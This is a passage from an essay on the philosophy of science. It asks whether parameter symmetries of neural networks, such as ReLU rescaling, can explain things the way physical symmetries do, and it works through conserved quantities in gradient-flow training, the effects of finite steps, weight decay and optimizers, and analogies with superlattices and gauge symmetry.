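If all three are true, rescaling symmetry can't explain anything about a ReLU network the way symmetry under displacement explains why momentum stays constant.

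A similar worry about made things is older than modern neural networks. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, Herbert Simon (1996) contrasts the "necessity" of natural phenomena, which obey natural law, with the "contingency" of artificial ones, which are shaped by goals and surroundings. For him, the "genuine problem" was how to make empirical claims about systems that might have been quite different in other circumstances.

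Simon first met the problem while studying administration. A good administrator, like a good actor, plays whatever role the organization provides, so a theory of administration seems to be only advice on playing roles well. Economics has the same difficulty. By watching a perfectly rational person, we could learn what the situation demanded but nothing about how that person thinks. Simon answered that people can't adapt perfectly. The limits on what they can work out affect their behaviour whatever their goals are, and a theory of those limits can be right or wrong.

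A network's symmetries resemble these limits more than adaptations. If a network labels every picture correctly, we learn the labels from its answers and little about the network. Its rescaling symmetry belongs to what Simon calls the inner environment, the substance and organization of the made thing, and does not depend on the pictures. His reply gives a reason to expect that made systems have regularities worth studying. But he was defending the possibility of a science of the artificial, and such a science might still consist of accurate descriptions rather than explanations.

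### What engineers choose and what follows from it

An engineer who picks ReLU automatically gets rescaling symmetry, because ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number. Similarly, anyone who draws a triangle with three equal sides also draws three equal angles. They could have drawn a different triangle, but not an equal-sided one with unequal angles. The first premise is therefore true, but "because of its architecture" covers both the engineer's choice and its mathematical consequence, and only the choice could have been different.

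People often choose a design without knowing what symmetries it will have. Simon says that human beings make artificial things "though not always or usually with full forethought". Neural networks are an example, since researchers had been training networks with hidden units for years before Robert Hecht-Nielsen described their permutation symmetry in 1990.

We can know a design without knowing its consequences. This partly answers the objection that if a symmetry follows from a design, it adds nothing to an explanation, because whatever follows from the symmetry also follows from the design. Simon gives the example of the first time-sharing computers, which served many users at once. Engineers had designed these machines, yet most of their predictions about performance were badly wrong, and they had to build the systems and watch them. Simon thought we could study computers "as we would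 rabbits or chipmunks".

But surprising consequences are not necessarily explanatory. A better answer to the objection is that the symmetry identifies which part of the design matters. Some engineers replace ReLU with leaky ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0.01·z when it is negative. The two functions differ for every negative input, but both commute with positive rescaling. If rescaling symmetry accounts for some feature of a ReLU network, the same account covers the leaky version, and it would be a mistake to attribute the feature to the fact that ReLU returns zero for negative inputs. A complete description of the design would include the relevant fact, but would not distinguish it from the many that make no difference.

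### Laws of nature could also have been different

The second premise is true, since engineers can replace ReLU with tanh. But this may not distinguish a network's symmetries from natural ones. Lange holds that natural symmetry principles are contingent too, because the laws might have singled out a centre of the universe.

He acknowledges that some philosophers disagree. Scientific essentialists, such as Brian Ellis, think that the laws of nature could not have been different. On their view, part of what it is to be electrically charged is to attract and repel other charges according to certain laws, so a property that followed other laws would not be charge. Someone who accepts this can say that natural laws have an absolute necessity that no engineering decision could have.

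But essentialism works better for charge than for symmetry principles. The nature of charge may determine how charges behave, but it is hard to see what thing's nature could determine how forces that don't exist would have behaved. In *There sweep great general principles which all the laws seem to follow*, Lange (2012) argues that essentialists have to treat every conservation law as a coincidence among the forces that happen to exist. If so, essentialists, who distinguish most sharply between nature and networks, also have to give up the idea that conservation laws constrain the forces.

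If natural symmetries and network symmetries are both contingent, the difference between them must lie in how much would have to change before they failed. The philosopher James Woodward treats this robustness as a matter of degree, and wants to replace the division between laws and accidents with a scale of how stable generalizations are. A network's symmetries rank fairly high on such a scale. Rescaling and permutation symmetry would both survive different training pictures, a different learning rate or twice as many hidden units. A switch to tanh would break rescaling symmetry but not permutation symmetry.

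Lange thinks there is also a sharp line between laws and accidents. His stability test is meant to draw it. A set of truths passes if they would all still be true under every supposition consistent with the set.

### A ReLU network under Lange's test

Lange does not discuss neural networks, so the application that follows extends his account. He does discuss a car that accelerates at a given rate whenever the driver presses the pedal down by a given distance on a dry, flat road. This regularity would still have held if the driver had pressed harder, but it might not have held if the engine had had six cylinders instead of four, so it fails the test.

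"This network uses ReLU" fails in the same way. Suppose the engineer had preferred tanh. This is consistent with the network using ReLU, because a manager might have overruled her, but the network might well have used tanh instead. Its use of ReLU is therefore an accident, like the size of gold cubes.

"Any network of this form that uses ReLU has rescaling symmetry" is, by contrast, a mathematical truth. It would be true whatever engineers preferred, and even if nobody had ever built a computer. Lange places mathematical truths in a stable set of their own, with a stronger necessity than the laws of nature have. He also thinks they can explain. For example, a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among three children, without cutting any, will fail every time because 3 does not divide 23.

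Together, these two claims imply that a particular network has rescaling symmetry. One is an accidental fact and the other is a mathematical truth. Laws of nature fall between the two, because they would still hold under some suppositions that would make accidental facts false, but unlike mathematical truths, they could have been false. Deriving the network's symmetry requires no such law.

The symmetry of Coulomb's law also has two parts. The electric force follows a certain formula, and algebra shows that a shift in position leaves the formula unchanged. This algebra is as mathematical as the algebra for ReLU, but the formula states a law of nature that would hold whatever anyone preferred, whereas a designer chose ReLU for the network.

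The laws of physics govern the hardware a network runs on, but they don't give the network its symmetry. Simon observes that almost nothing of interest about a working computer depends on its physical components. The algebra of rescaling would be the same if someone worked through the network with pencil and paper. The hardware does limit how closely a machine follows the algebra. For instance, one common 16-bit format can't store a number above 65,504, so multiplying a unit's weights by a million could ruin the output.

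A more serious objection comes from Lange's own work on sciences other than physics. *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (Lange 2002) argues that these sciences can have their own laws, even laws with exceptions. According to Boyle's law, halving the pressure on a gas doubles its volume. This is not exactly true of any real gas and is badly wrong at high pressures, but it is reliable enough for many purposes. Lange counts generalizations as the laws of a science if they form a set that is stable for the purposes of that field. The laws of island biogeography, which studies the plants and animals that live on islands, might even have remained reliable if some fundamental law of physics had failed.

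The objection that rescaling symmetry might be a law of a science of neural networks succeeds only for studies that hold the architecture fixed. A researcher who studies how training data affect one ReLU architecture is interested only in changes to the data, weights or training, and the symmetry would survive all of them. But researchers in the wider field routinely compare architectures and ask what would have happened if they had used tanh, so the fact that a network uses ReLU is not stable for the purposes of that field.

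### Superlattices and photonic crystals

Chosen symmetries rank below natural symmetry principles on Lange's test, but this does not establish the third premise. A symmetry might explain without having the status of a law, and some chosen symmetries in physics do.

The atoms in a crystal form a pattern that repeats at regular distances, so shifting the pattern by one repeat leaves it unchanged, if we ignore the edges. In 1970 Leo Esaki and Raphael Tsu at IBM proposed adding a second, artificial pattern to a semiconductor by growing thin layers of alternating composition. The pattern would repeat about every 10 nanometres, nearly twenty times the repeat distance of a typical semiconductor crystal. Physicists call the result a superlattice. A photonic crystal applies the same idea to light, with materials that alternate over distances comparable to a wavelength. The manufacturer chooses the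 spacing in both superlattices and photonic crystals.

These structures have band gaps, which are ranges of energy that electrons cannot have inside them, or ranges of frequency at which light cannot travel through them. The explanation starts from a theorem that Felix Bloch proved in 1928 for electrons in ordinary crystals. Suppose that the structure repeats at a distance a. A shift by a leaves the wave equation unchanged, so apart from some borderline cases we can build every wave of a given frequency out of waves that the shift merely multiplies by a number λ:

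ψ(x + a) = λ·ψ(x)

Here ψ(x) is the wave at position x. If λ has size 1, the wave is equally strong in every layer and can travel. Otherwise, it fades in one direction and grows in the other, so it can't carry light or electrons through a long structure.

For a stack of flat layers that absorb nothing, each frequency has two such waves, with multipliers λ and 1/λ. Their sum

S = λ + 1/λ

is a real number that depends on the frequency and the layers. When S lies between −2 and 2, both multipliers have size 1. When S lies outside that range, one multiplier is larger than 1 in size and the other smaller, and the frequency is in a band gap.

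Suppose that a manufacturer alternates two materials in which light travels 1.5 and 3 times slower than in empty space, and makes each layer a quarter of a wavelength thick for a particular shade of green. For green light that hits the stack head-on, the equations for light give

S = −(3/1.5 + 1.5/3) = −2.5

so λ is −2 or −½. The wave halves in strength with every pair of layers, and its brightness, which goes as the square of its strength, falls to a quarter. With air on both sides, ten pairs let through about four millionths of the green light and reflect the rest.

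Periodicity alone doesn't guarantee a gap. If the two materials were the same, S would never leave the range from −2 to 2. Bloch's theorem limits the form the waves can take, and the properties of the layers determine which frequencies travel. But symmetries in physics usually explain in combination with other facts. Symmetry under displacement, for example, yields conservation of momentum only when combined with a law of motion.

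The manufacturer chose the spacing to reflect green light. That choice explains why the layers are there, and the repeating layers explain why green light doesn't get through. These explanations answer different questions, so they don't compete. More generally, a fact can have an explanation and still explain other things. Lange makes this point about conservation laws, which can constrain the forces even if a symmetry principle explains why those laws hold.

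Opals give further reason to doubt that a designer's choice stops a symmetry from explaining. Precious opal consists of tiny silica spheres in regular stacks, which produce flashes of colour by reflecting particular wavelengths in particular directions. The spheres in common opal lack this order, and the stone doesn't flash. Manufacturers also grow opals with regular stacks of spheres. It would be strange to say that periodicity explains the colours of natural opals but not those of manufactured ones.

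A defender of the argument might reply that periodicity does not explain as a natural principle does, because it does not limit what the laws of nature can be. The periodicity of the green mirror and the manufactured opal does not limit the laws, but neither does that of the mined opal, whose structure nobody chose. Periodicity is not a requirement on the laws because it belongs to particular objects, whether or not anyone designed them.

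Lange illustrates a constraint with a rule that people made. Two judges, in separate trials, sentence Smith and Jones to more than five years in prison for possessing 100 kilograms of marijuana. If each judge had weighed only the facts of the case, the similarity would be a coincidence. But if a law sets a minimum of five years for that crime, the law explains why the sentences are alike, and an account of each judge's separate reasoning would be misleading. Legislators could have set a different minimum, or none. Lange offers this only as an analogy for conservation laws, but it fits networks more closely. When two teams train ReLU networks on unrelated data and both end up with rescaling symmetry, the similarity is explained by the architectural feature the networks share rather than by the details of the training runs.

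### A network that nobody designed

Suppose biologists discovered an animal whose nerve cells work exactly like ReLU units, with the strengths of their connections as the weights. Although nobody designed the animal, doubling the strengths of a cell's incoming connections and halving those of its outgoing ones would leave the animal's responses unchanged, by the same algebra that applies to a network in a computer.

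An engineer could copy the animal's network into software, connection by connection. The software would share the features of the original that follow from the symmetry, and the same derivations would apply to it. Suppose the symmetry explains one of these features in the animal, such as why two animals with very different connection strengths respond to everything in the same way. Anyone who thinks a symmetry can't explain anything if a designer chose it must then accept the derivation as an explanation for the animal but reject it for the copy. Simon holds that we can analyse both birds and airplanes by the methods of natural science, without considering purpose.

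The defender could drop the reference to choice and claim instead that something that could have been otherwise cannot explain in the way a natural principle does. This claim would apply to both the animal and the copy, because evolution might have produced a different nervous system. In *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, Beatty takes up the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's comparison of evolution to a videotape that would end differently on each replay, and concludes that biology has no laws of its own.

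One of Beatty's examples is Mendel's first law, according to which an organism with two versions of a gene passes each of them on to half of its sperm or egg cells. Some genes break this rule. More importantly for Beatty, the rule itself evolved, and a different starting point could have led to different proportions. His argument has the same form as the argument from choice, but with evolution in the role of the engineer.

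Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, replies that a second generalization underlies the contingent one. Mendel's rule is contingent because the conditions that led to it might not have obtained. But the claim that the rule will hold after those conditions obtain does not depend on whether they do. Likewise, the claim that any ReLU network has rescaling symmetry does not depend on whether anyone uses ReLU. A tanh network is not a counterexample to that claim, just as a parachutist, an example Sober borrows from the philosopher Martin Carrier, is not a counterexample to the law of free fall. The law covers only bodies on which gravity alone acts, and air resistance also acts on the parachutist.

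*Laws of biological design*, another reply to Beatty, uses an example that involves symmetry. *Laws of biological design* argues that the structure of spherical viruses obeys a biological law, even though evolution need not have produced any such viruses. Their shells consist of 60T protein subunits, where

T = h² + hk + k²

and h and k are whole numbers. The formula allows shells of 60, 180 or 240 subunits but not 120. The factor of 60 comes from the symmetry of the shell, which is that of a twenty-sided die. Such a die has 60 orientations that look the same if its faces are blank.

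According to *Natural law and universality in the philosophy of biology*, biological generalizations depend on contingent conditions, but this doesn't reduce their power to explain and isn't unique to biology. Astronomers explain an eclipse by the positions of the sun, moon and earth, even though any of these could have been different. French and Saatsi go further and give symmetries a role roughly like that of a contingent starting condition, so that an outcome can depend on a symmetry just as an eclipse depends on where the moon is.

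The explanation of an eclipse combines the contingent positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon with the law of gravity, and the explanation of a band gap combines a chosen spacing with the laws of light or of electrons. But a network's symmetry follows from a chosen architecture and some algebra, and engineers also chose the rule by which training changes the weights. Someone could therefore accept that contingent facts help to explain but insist that every good explanation must include a law of nature.

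Sober's discussion of population genetics suggests that this demand is too strong. According to a theorem Ronald Fisher published in 1930, natural selection raises a population's fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the variation in fitness that comes from the separate effects of genes. Sober points out that the theorem is a mathematical truth once the kind of population it covers is spelled out. Biologists can still use it to explain why one population adapts faster than another. Sober is willing to call the theorem a law, whereas Beatty reserves that word for empirical claims, but Sober sees no real disagreement between them on this point. Fisher's theorem connects a feature of a population with how the population changes over time. For a network's symmetry to explain in the same way, there would have to be a theorem connecting the symmetry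 with how the weights change during training.

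## Conserved quantities in training

Theorems of this kind exist for gradient flow, training idealized as continuous motion. As the learning rate η shrinks towards zero, the steps of gradient descent merge into a smooth path down the slope of the loss. If a network has rescaling symmetry, some function of its weights stays constant along that path, whatever the network is learning. Such a function is a conserved quantity, like the total momentum of the two skaters.

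### A network with two weights

The smallest network with rescaling symmetry has one input, one output, and one hidden unit without an activation function:

f(x) = u·v·x

Here v is the incoming weight and u the outgoing one. Rescaling multiplies v by a positive number α and divides u by α, which leaves the loss L unchanged:

L(u/α, α·v) = L(u, v)

The right side does not contain α, so the left side cannot change when α moves slightly away from 1. Such a move lowers u at the rate u and raises v at the rate v. The two effects on the loss must therefore cancel:

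u·∂L/∂u = v·∂L/∂v

This equation holds at every setting of the weights, for any data and any loss computed from the outputs. Under gradient flow, u changes at the rate −∂L/∂u and v at the rate −∂L/∂v, which gives

d(u² − v²)/dt = −2(u·∂L/∂u − v·∂L/∂v) = 0

So u² − v² stays constant throughout training.

Suppose that the correct output is always six times the input. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the squared-error loss is ½(uv − 6)². Training stops when uv reaches 6, which can happen anywhere on the curve uv = 6, but the conserved quantity u² − v² determines where. A network that starts at u = 2 and v = 1 has u² − v² = 3, so its weights must end at the only positive solution, u ≈ 2.77 and v ≈ 2.16. A network that starts at (1, 1) has u² − v² = 0, so both weights must end at √6, about 2.45. The two trained networks compute the same function, 6x, with different weights.

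Different data would change the final weights but not u² − v². If the target function were −6x, the network that started at (2, 1) would end near (2.77, −2.16), and u² − v² would still be 3.

Picturing the weights as a point on a map helps show why this works. At (2, 1), rescaling moves the point in the direction (2, −1) or the reverse, because one weight grows in proportion as the other shrinks. Training moves it along (1, 2), at right angles to the rescaling. The two directions are at right angles everywhere on the map, since the loss has no slope in a direction that leaves it unchanged. If u² − v² is treated as the height of the map, the height rises most steeply in the direction of the symmetry, which at (2, 1) is (2, −1). Training therefore moves the point along a contour line of u² − v², which is a hyperbola.

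The same derivation works for each hidden unit of a ReLU network. The conserved quantity is the sum of the squares of the unit's incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. Kunin and colleagues obtained this result from a general theorem that also covers two other symmetries. For weights with scale invariance, the conserved quantity is the sum of their squares. The third symmetry comes from softmax, the last step of most classifiers, which turns a score for each class into a probability. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to all the weights that lead from one unit to the scores. Under gradient flow, the sum of those weights stays constant.

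### Finite steps and weight decay

Real training takes steps of finite size, and then u² − v² drifts. Let L′ be the slope of the loss with respect to the product uv, which in the example is uv − 6. One step changes u to u − ηL′v and v to v − ηL′u. After squaring and subtracting, the terms in η cancel, but the terms in η² do not:

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²L′²) × old (u² − v²)

With η = 0.1 and a start at (2, 1), L′ is −4, so the first step multiplies the difference between the squared weights by 0.84, reducing it from 3 to 2.52. Later steps change it less because L′ approaches 0 as the network learns. The difference settles at about 2.45, and training ends near (2.71, 2.21). With η = 0.01, the difference falls by about 1.2 per cent in total. The network that starts at (1, 1) keeps its difference of 0 at any step size, because each step only multiplies the difference.

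The loss keeps its symmetry throughout. Each step still starts at right angles to the symmetry direction, but the step is straight and the contour line of the conserved quantity is curved, so the step ends slightly off the line.

Weight decay affects the conserved quantity differently. Many engineers shrink every weight by a small fraction at each step, to discourage large weights. In the continuous version, this adds −λu to the rate at which u changes and −λv to the rate for v, where λ sets the strength of the decay. Then

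d(u² − v²)/dt = −2λ(u² − v²)

and the difference shrinks exponentially, by a factor of e^(−2λt) after time t. With λ = 0.1, both starting points lead to the same place, (2.43, 2.43), where the product is 5.9 instead of 6. Weight decay has the same effect as adding ½λ(u² + v²) to the loss. Rescaling changes that extra term, so the total that training reduces no longer has the symmetry, even though the network's function does.

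### Predictions for an image classifier

Kunin and colleagues combined these effects into equations for how each quantity should change in realistic training. Let D be the difference of squares for a ReLU unit. Their equation is

D(t) = e^(−2λt)·D(0) + η·∫ e^(−2λ(t−τ))·(|g_in|² − |g_out|²) dτ

where g_in and g_out are the gradients for the incoming and outgoing weights, and the integral runs from the start of training to time t. The first term is the original value fading under weight decay. The second adds up the drift from finite steps, and the older contributions fade in the same way. If η and λ are both zero, D never changes.

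They tested the equations on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 18 million weights. They trained it to sort the 100,000 small training pictures of a dataset called Tiny ImageNet into 200 classes, using a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 256 pictures, and several strengths of weight decay. Individual weights moved erratically over the 100 passes through the data, but the combinations of weights tied to symmetries followed smooth curves, and the predicted curves almost exactly matched the measured ones. The paper shows the fit as overlaid curves and doesn't report a numerical error.

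Of the three kinds of prediction, the one for the weights before softmax is the most impressive because it can be made before training begins. Its equation needs only the sum of the weights at the start and the weight decay. At λ = 0.001, each sum should fall to about 2 per cent of its initial value over the 100 passes, or about 39,000 steps, regardless of the pictures. The other two equations need the sizes of the gradients, which do depend on the pictures. Kunin and colleagues measured these during the same run and added them up, so their curves for rescaling and scale invariance are closer to running totals than to forecasts.

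The paper also derives exact step-by-step versions of all three equations for training without momentum. Any such run must satisfy these, apart from rounding errors, because they follow algebraically from the symmetry and the update rule. The close fit shows that the continuous equations approximate the real steps well. A poor fit would not have shown that the network lacked the symmetry. The physicists at Brookhaven, by contrast, could have looked for the omega-minus and found nothing.

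The equations also leave most of training undetermined. In VGG-16 with batch normalization, Kunin and colleagues count 12,751 combinations of weights that their theory describes, about one for every 1,400 weights.

### Friction and Noether's theorem

These results resemble Noether's theorem, but that theorem needs a Lagrangian, and in the standard cases force determines acceleration. In gradient flow, the slope of the loss acts as the force, and it determines velocity. This is Wigner's imaginary law of motion, F = mv, under which energy need not stay constant. Training is meant to reduce the loss, which is something like energy. A frictionless ball conserves its energy, so it would roll back and forth in a bowl forever instead of settling at the bottom.

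Friction alone is enough to separate a symmetry from its usual conservation law. A puck on a level table obeys the same equation of motion wherever it is, so shifting it makes no difference. Without friction its momentum stays constant. With friction the momentum dies away, although every spot on the table is still like every other. If the puck has mass m and position q, and μ measures the friction, then (with a dot for a rate of change and two dots for the rate of change of that rate)

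m·q̈ + μ·q̇ = 0

It follows that m·q̇ + μ·q stays constant. If μ is zero, this quantity is the puck's momentum. If m is negligible, it is μ times the puck's position, so the puck stays where it is. Gradient flow is this fully damped case. The sum of the weights before softmax corresponds to the puck's position, so the symmetry conserves that sum, whereas in frictionless mechanics it would conserve a momentum.

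Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, found a way to bring training closer to mechanics. Gradient descent with a finite learning rate approximately follows the equation

(η/2)·θ̈ + θ̇ = −∇L

where θ stands for all the weights and ∇L for the slope of the loss. Finite steps therefore act like a small mass of η/2. This equation does have a Lagrangian, provided that one multiplies the usual difference between kinetic and potential energy by e^(2t/η), a factor that grows with time to allow for friction. As η goes to zero, the mass vanishes and the factor grows without limit, so this Lagrangian is not available for gradient flow itself.

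Once they had a Lagrangian, Tanaka and Kunin could use Noether's theorem to follow the quantity that would have stayed constant without friction. For a rotation or a shift, this quantity decays exponentially, and in the fully damped limit it is zero from the start. Scale invariance is more complicated because multiplying the weights by a number also multiplies their velocities, which changes the kinetic energy but not the loss. Tanaka and Kunin call this "kinetic symmetry breaking".

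They left rescaling symmetry for future work, but the network with two weights is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that u and v move with mass m and friction μ, and let C = u·u̇ − v·v̇, which is half the rate at which u² − v² changes. The equation of motion and the symmetry together give

m·Ċ + μ·C = m·(u̇² − v̇²)

If m is zero, C is zero and u² − v² stays constant, although Noether's theorem does not cover this case. The quantity is not conserved if μ is zero, when the network behaves like a ball rolling over the loss without friction. Noether's theorem gives no replacement there, because rescaling changes the kinetic energy.

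Tanaka and Kunin say their work brings all the known conservation laws of training under Noether's theorem, with gradient flow as the limit of zero mass. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, reply that this limit shows only that the weights move at right angles to each symmetry direction. The objection seems right, and it is serious, because that result follows from the symmetry of the loss without any mechanics and does not settle whether any function of the weights stays constant.

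The mechanical picture is more useful for explaining how the laws fail. In one experiment with VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16 with batch normalization, Tanaka and Kunin trained two networks whose initial weights differed only in scale. Both started with the same loss but then followed different loss curves, so a symmetry of the loss need not be a symmetry of training. In another experiment, they enforced the conservation law that finite steps break by resetting the length of each group of normalized weights to its original value after every step. At a learning rate of about 0.001 the resetting made almost no difference, but at about 0.03 the networks without it reached higher accuracy on new pictures. They argue that the changing lengths adjust the size of later steps, much as some hand-designed optimizers do.

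### Four symmetries and three conserved quantities

In all the examples so far, each continuous symmetry came with a conserved quantity under gradient flow. Nguyen and Montúfar show that this can fail even without finite steps or weight decay. Their example is a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no activation function:

f(x) = U·Vᵀ·x

U and V are 2 × 2 matrices, so there are eight weights. For any invertible matrix S, replacing U by U·S and V by V·(S⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the function unchanged. S has four entries, which gives four independent symmetries. Two of them rescale one hidden unit each, a third mixes the two units symmetrically, and the fourth rotates them into each other.

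Let a and b be the outgoing weights of the two units (the columns of U), and c and d their incoming weights (the columns of V). Each is a pair of numbers, and a·b means a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. Gradient flow conserves three quantities:

a·a − c·c

b·b − d·d

a·b − c·d

The first two are the familiar differences of squares, and the third belongs to the symmetric mixing. No fourth quantity exists. Nguyen and Montúfar take this from work by Sibylle Marcotte, Rémi Gribonval and Gabriel Peyré, who in 2023 worked out how to tell when a list of conserved quantities is complete. They count a quantity as conserved only if it stays constant for every dataset and every starting point. The requirement must cover every dataset because, with a single fixed dataset, the weights follow one set of paths, and near a typical point there are always functions that are constant along those paths.

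A list of conserved quantities is complete if no further independent one can be added to it. Any other conserved quantity should then be a function of those on the list, at least near each point. Nguyen and Montúfar found that the published proof of this implication was insufficient and supplied a new one.

To see why the rotation yields nothing, compare it with the symmetric mixing. The mixing changes a at the rate b and b at the rate a, with the opposite signs for c and d. Training moves at right angles to this, so

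b·ȧ + a·ḃ − d·ċ − c·ḋ = 0

By the product rule, the left side is the rate at which a·b − c·d changes, so that quantity stays constant. The rotation changes a at the rate b but b at the rate −a, and likewise for c and d. Training moves at right angles to this too:

b·ȧ − a·ḃ + d·ċ − c·ḋ = 0

The left side now has a minus sign where the product rule has a plus, and it is not the rate of change of any smooth function of a₁ and b₁. If it were the rate of change of such a function h, then h would have to change at the rate b₁ as a₁ increased and at the rate −a₁ as b₁ increased. Differentiating the first rate with respect to b₁ gives 1, and differentiating the second with respect to a₁ gives −1. For a smooth function these two results must be equal, so there is no such h.

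Nguyen and Montúfar turn this check into a general test. A symmetry assigns a direction of motion to every setting of the weights. If these directions pass the check for every pair of weights, they are locally the gradient of some function, and gradient flow conserves that function. The test also finds conserved quantities that the theorem of Kunin and colleagues does not cover. For example, in the network f(x) = w₁·e^(2w₂)·x, adding a number g to w₂ and dividing w₁ by e^(2g) leaves the output unchanged, and gradient flow conserves w₂ − w₁².

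A symmetry that fails the test can still lead to a conserved quantity if multiplying its directions by a factor that varies with position makes them pass. For example, a ball in a round bowl with so much friction that its mass is negligible slides straight towards the centre, so its compass bearing from the centre never changes. The directions of the rotation fail the test, but they pass after division by the square of the distance from the centre, and the conserved quantity they lead to is the bearing. In the linear network no such factor exists, and combining the rotation with the other three symmetries doesn't help.

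The reason is that alternating between training examples can move the weights in a direction that no single example can. Similarly, a car cannot move directly sideways, but a driver can work it sideways into a parking space by steering while going forwards and backwards. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that the number of independent conserved quantities is the number of weights minus the number of independent directions that training can reach, including those that require alternation. In the linear network, single examples can push the eight weights in only four independent directions at a typical setting, which leaves four for the symmetries. Alternation adds a fifth direction, so there are 8 − 5 = 3 independent conserved quantities.

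The rotation therefore limits how the weights can move at each moment but not where they can eventually go. Training on one dataset after another could return the network to its original function with its hidden units mixed differently. Unlike in the network with two weights, the starting point and the final function do not fix the final weights here, because the weights that compute a given function form a four-dimensional family and the three conserved quantities leave one dimension open. The quantities still give some information about the final weights. Nguyen and Montúfar show that when the linear network learns to multiply its input by a number, they determine how strongly each trained matrix stretches its inputs.

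The gap between symmetries and conserved quantities is much larger in attention. For queries and keys of 128 numbers, and without rotary embedding, the matrix M that cancels between them has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, each an independent symmetry, but there are only 8,256 conserved quantities. The difference of 8,128 equals the number of independent rotations. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that the list of conserved quantities for attention is complete, which Marcotte and colleagues had left open. Nguyen and Montúfar also trained a language model with a constant learning rate. The quantities stayed roughly constant as the model learned, but for some groups of weights the drift grew over long training.

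If gradient flow conserves a quantity for every dataset, the loss has a corresponding symmetry. Moving the weights in the direction in which that quantity rises most steeply leaves the loss unchanged, at least for small movements. The converse does not always hold, since some symmetries have no conserved quantity. By French and Saatsi's standard, which asks what would have been different, the conservation law depends on the symmetry, even though a purely deductive standard would have conservation laws explain symmetries. Under gradient flow, removing every continuous symmetry would also remove the conservation law, but an engineer can destroy the law by changing the training rule and leave the symmetry untouched.

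### The parts played by architecture and training rule

Changing the architecture changes what training conserves. If the hidden unit of the two-weight network squares its sum, so that f(x) = u·(v·x)², then multiplying v by α and dividing u by α² leaves f unchanged, and the conserved quantity becomes v² − 2u². Nguyen and Montúfar prove a general version for deep networks whose activation functions are powers, under a condition that rules out unexpected extra symmetries. If the unit uses tanh, the network has no continuous symmetry, and different inputs move u and v in different directions, so no function of the two weights stays constant for every dataset.

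But the same architecture can conserve different quantities under different training rules. Suppose an engineer gives u twice the learning rate of v. The symmetry still guarantees that u·∂L/∂u equals v·∂L/∂v, but training now conserves u²/2 − v². Training from (2, 1) with very small steps ends near (3.09, 1.94).

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam adjust the step for each weight separately, dividing it by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. Without memory of earlier steps, this rule would move every weight at the same speed, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. From (2, 1), u and v would then rise together, and training would end at (3, 2). The difference u − v would stay at 1, but the difference of squares would grow from 3 to 5, although the network and its rescaling symmetry are the same as before. Because Adam keeps a running record of past gradients, in general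 neither quantity stays exactly constant.

| Training rule, starting from (2, 1) | Constant quantity | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | u² − v² | (2.77, 2.16) |
| Gradient flow, u twice as fast | u²/2 − v² | (3.09, 1.94) |
| Sign of the gradient only, very small steps | u − v | (3, 2) |
| Gradient descent with η = 0.1 | none | (2.71, 2.21) |
| Gradient flow with weight decay λ = 0.1 | none | (2.43, 2.43) |

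Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, is a milder change. Tanaka and Kunin find that it gives the weights a mass of η(1 + β)/2 and reduces the friction to 1 − β. As η goes to zero, the mass still vanishes and training follows the same path as gradient flow, only faster, so the usual conserved quantities are still conserved in the limit. With small but finite steps, they drift more than they would without momentum. For two runs that learn at the same overall speed, the equation implies that momentum multiplies the drift by about (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 for the common choice β = 0.9.

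When Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16 with weight decay at β = 0.99, the sums of weights before softmax oscillated around zero instead of fading smoothly towards it, as the theory had predicted. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.005, their formula gives one full oscillation about every 290 steps.

Lange's explanation of conservation laws in physics combines a symmetry principle with a law of motion, and so does the explanation of why u² − v² is still 3 after training. The architecture ensures that the loss has zero slope along every symmetry direction. This holds for every dataset and every training rule in the table, because it concerns only the loss, not how the weights move. The training rule determines how the weights move in response to the slope, and therefore whether any quantity stays constant and which one. The initial weights set the value of that quantity. Language models usually train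 with an adaptive optimizer, finite steps and weight decay, so quantities like u² − v² are at best roughly constant in them, but the slope along symmetry directions is still exactly zero.

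## Redundant descriptions and real differences between networks

Under gradient flow, the two-weight network that starts at (2, 1) and the one that starts at (1, 1) both learn the function 6x but end with different weights. If the two final sets of weights are just two descriptions of one network, nothing can depend on which of them training reaches, and the conserved quantity that distinguishes them reflects only the notation. If they are different networks that compute the same function, the difference might explain something.

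### Gauge symmetry

Physicists face the same question about their symmetries. The electric potential assigns a voltage to every point in space, and the force on a given charge depends only on how steeply the potential changes from place to place, so adding 100 volts everywhere changes no forces. Physicists usually conclude that both sets of numbers describe the same situation, just as two maps can describe the same land when one measures heights from sea level and the other from the Dead Sea. This kind of symmetry is a redundancy, meaning that it connects different descriptions of one state rather than different states.

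The full theory of electromagnetism has a second potential, for magnetism, and allows much more freedom, because the amount added can vary from place to place and from moment to moment as long as the two potentials change together. Physicists call this a gauge symmetry, and they have a strong reason to treat it as redundancy. If the potentials for some history of the world are altered only after noon, they still satisfy the equations and agree with the originals about the whole morning. If the two sets of potentials described different histories, the morning's events would not determine the afternoon's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this apparent failure of determinism disappears if only quantities that gauge transformations leave unchanged are physically real.

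This solution has a drawback. In the Aharonov–Bohm effect, electrons pass on both sides of a coil and form a pattern on a screen. A magnetic field inside the coil shifts the pattern, although the field is zero everywhere the electrons go. The magnetic potential is not zero there, but its value at any one point is arbitrary. Only its total around a loop enclosing the coil is not arbitrary, and that total does not belong to any one point, so the coil seems to act at a distance. Philosophers still disagree about which parts of a gauge theory correspond to something real and which are what Michael Redhead called "surplus structure".

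Galileo's ship is a different case, because anyone on the quay can see whether it is sailing. Rest and motion are two different states of the ship, though experiments inside the cabin give the same results in both. The philosopher Peter Kosso concluded that we can observe symmetries of this kind directly, whereas the evidence for gauge symmetries is always indirect. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace dispute his claim about gauge symmetries.

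### Reading a network's weights

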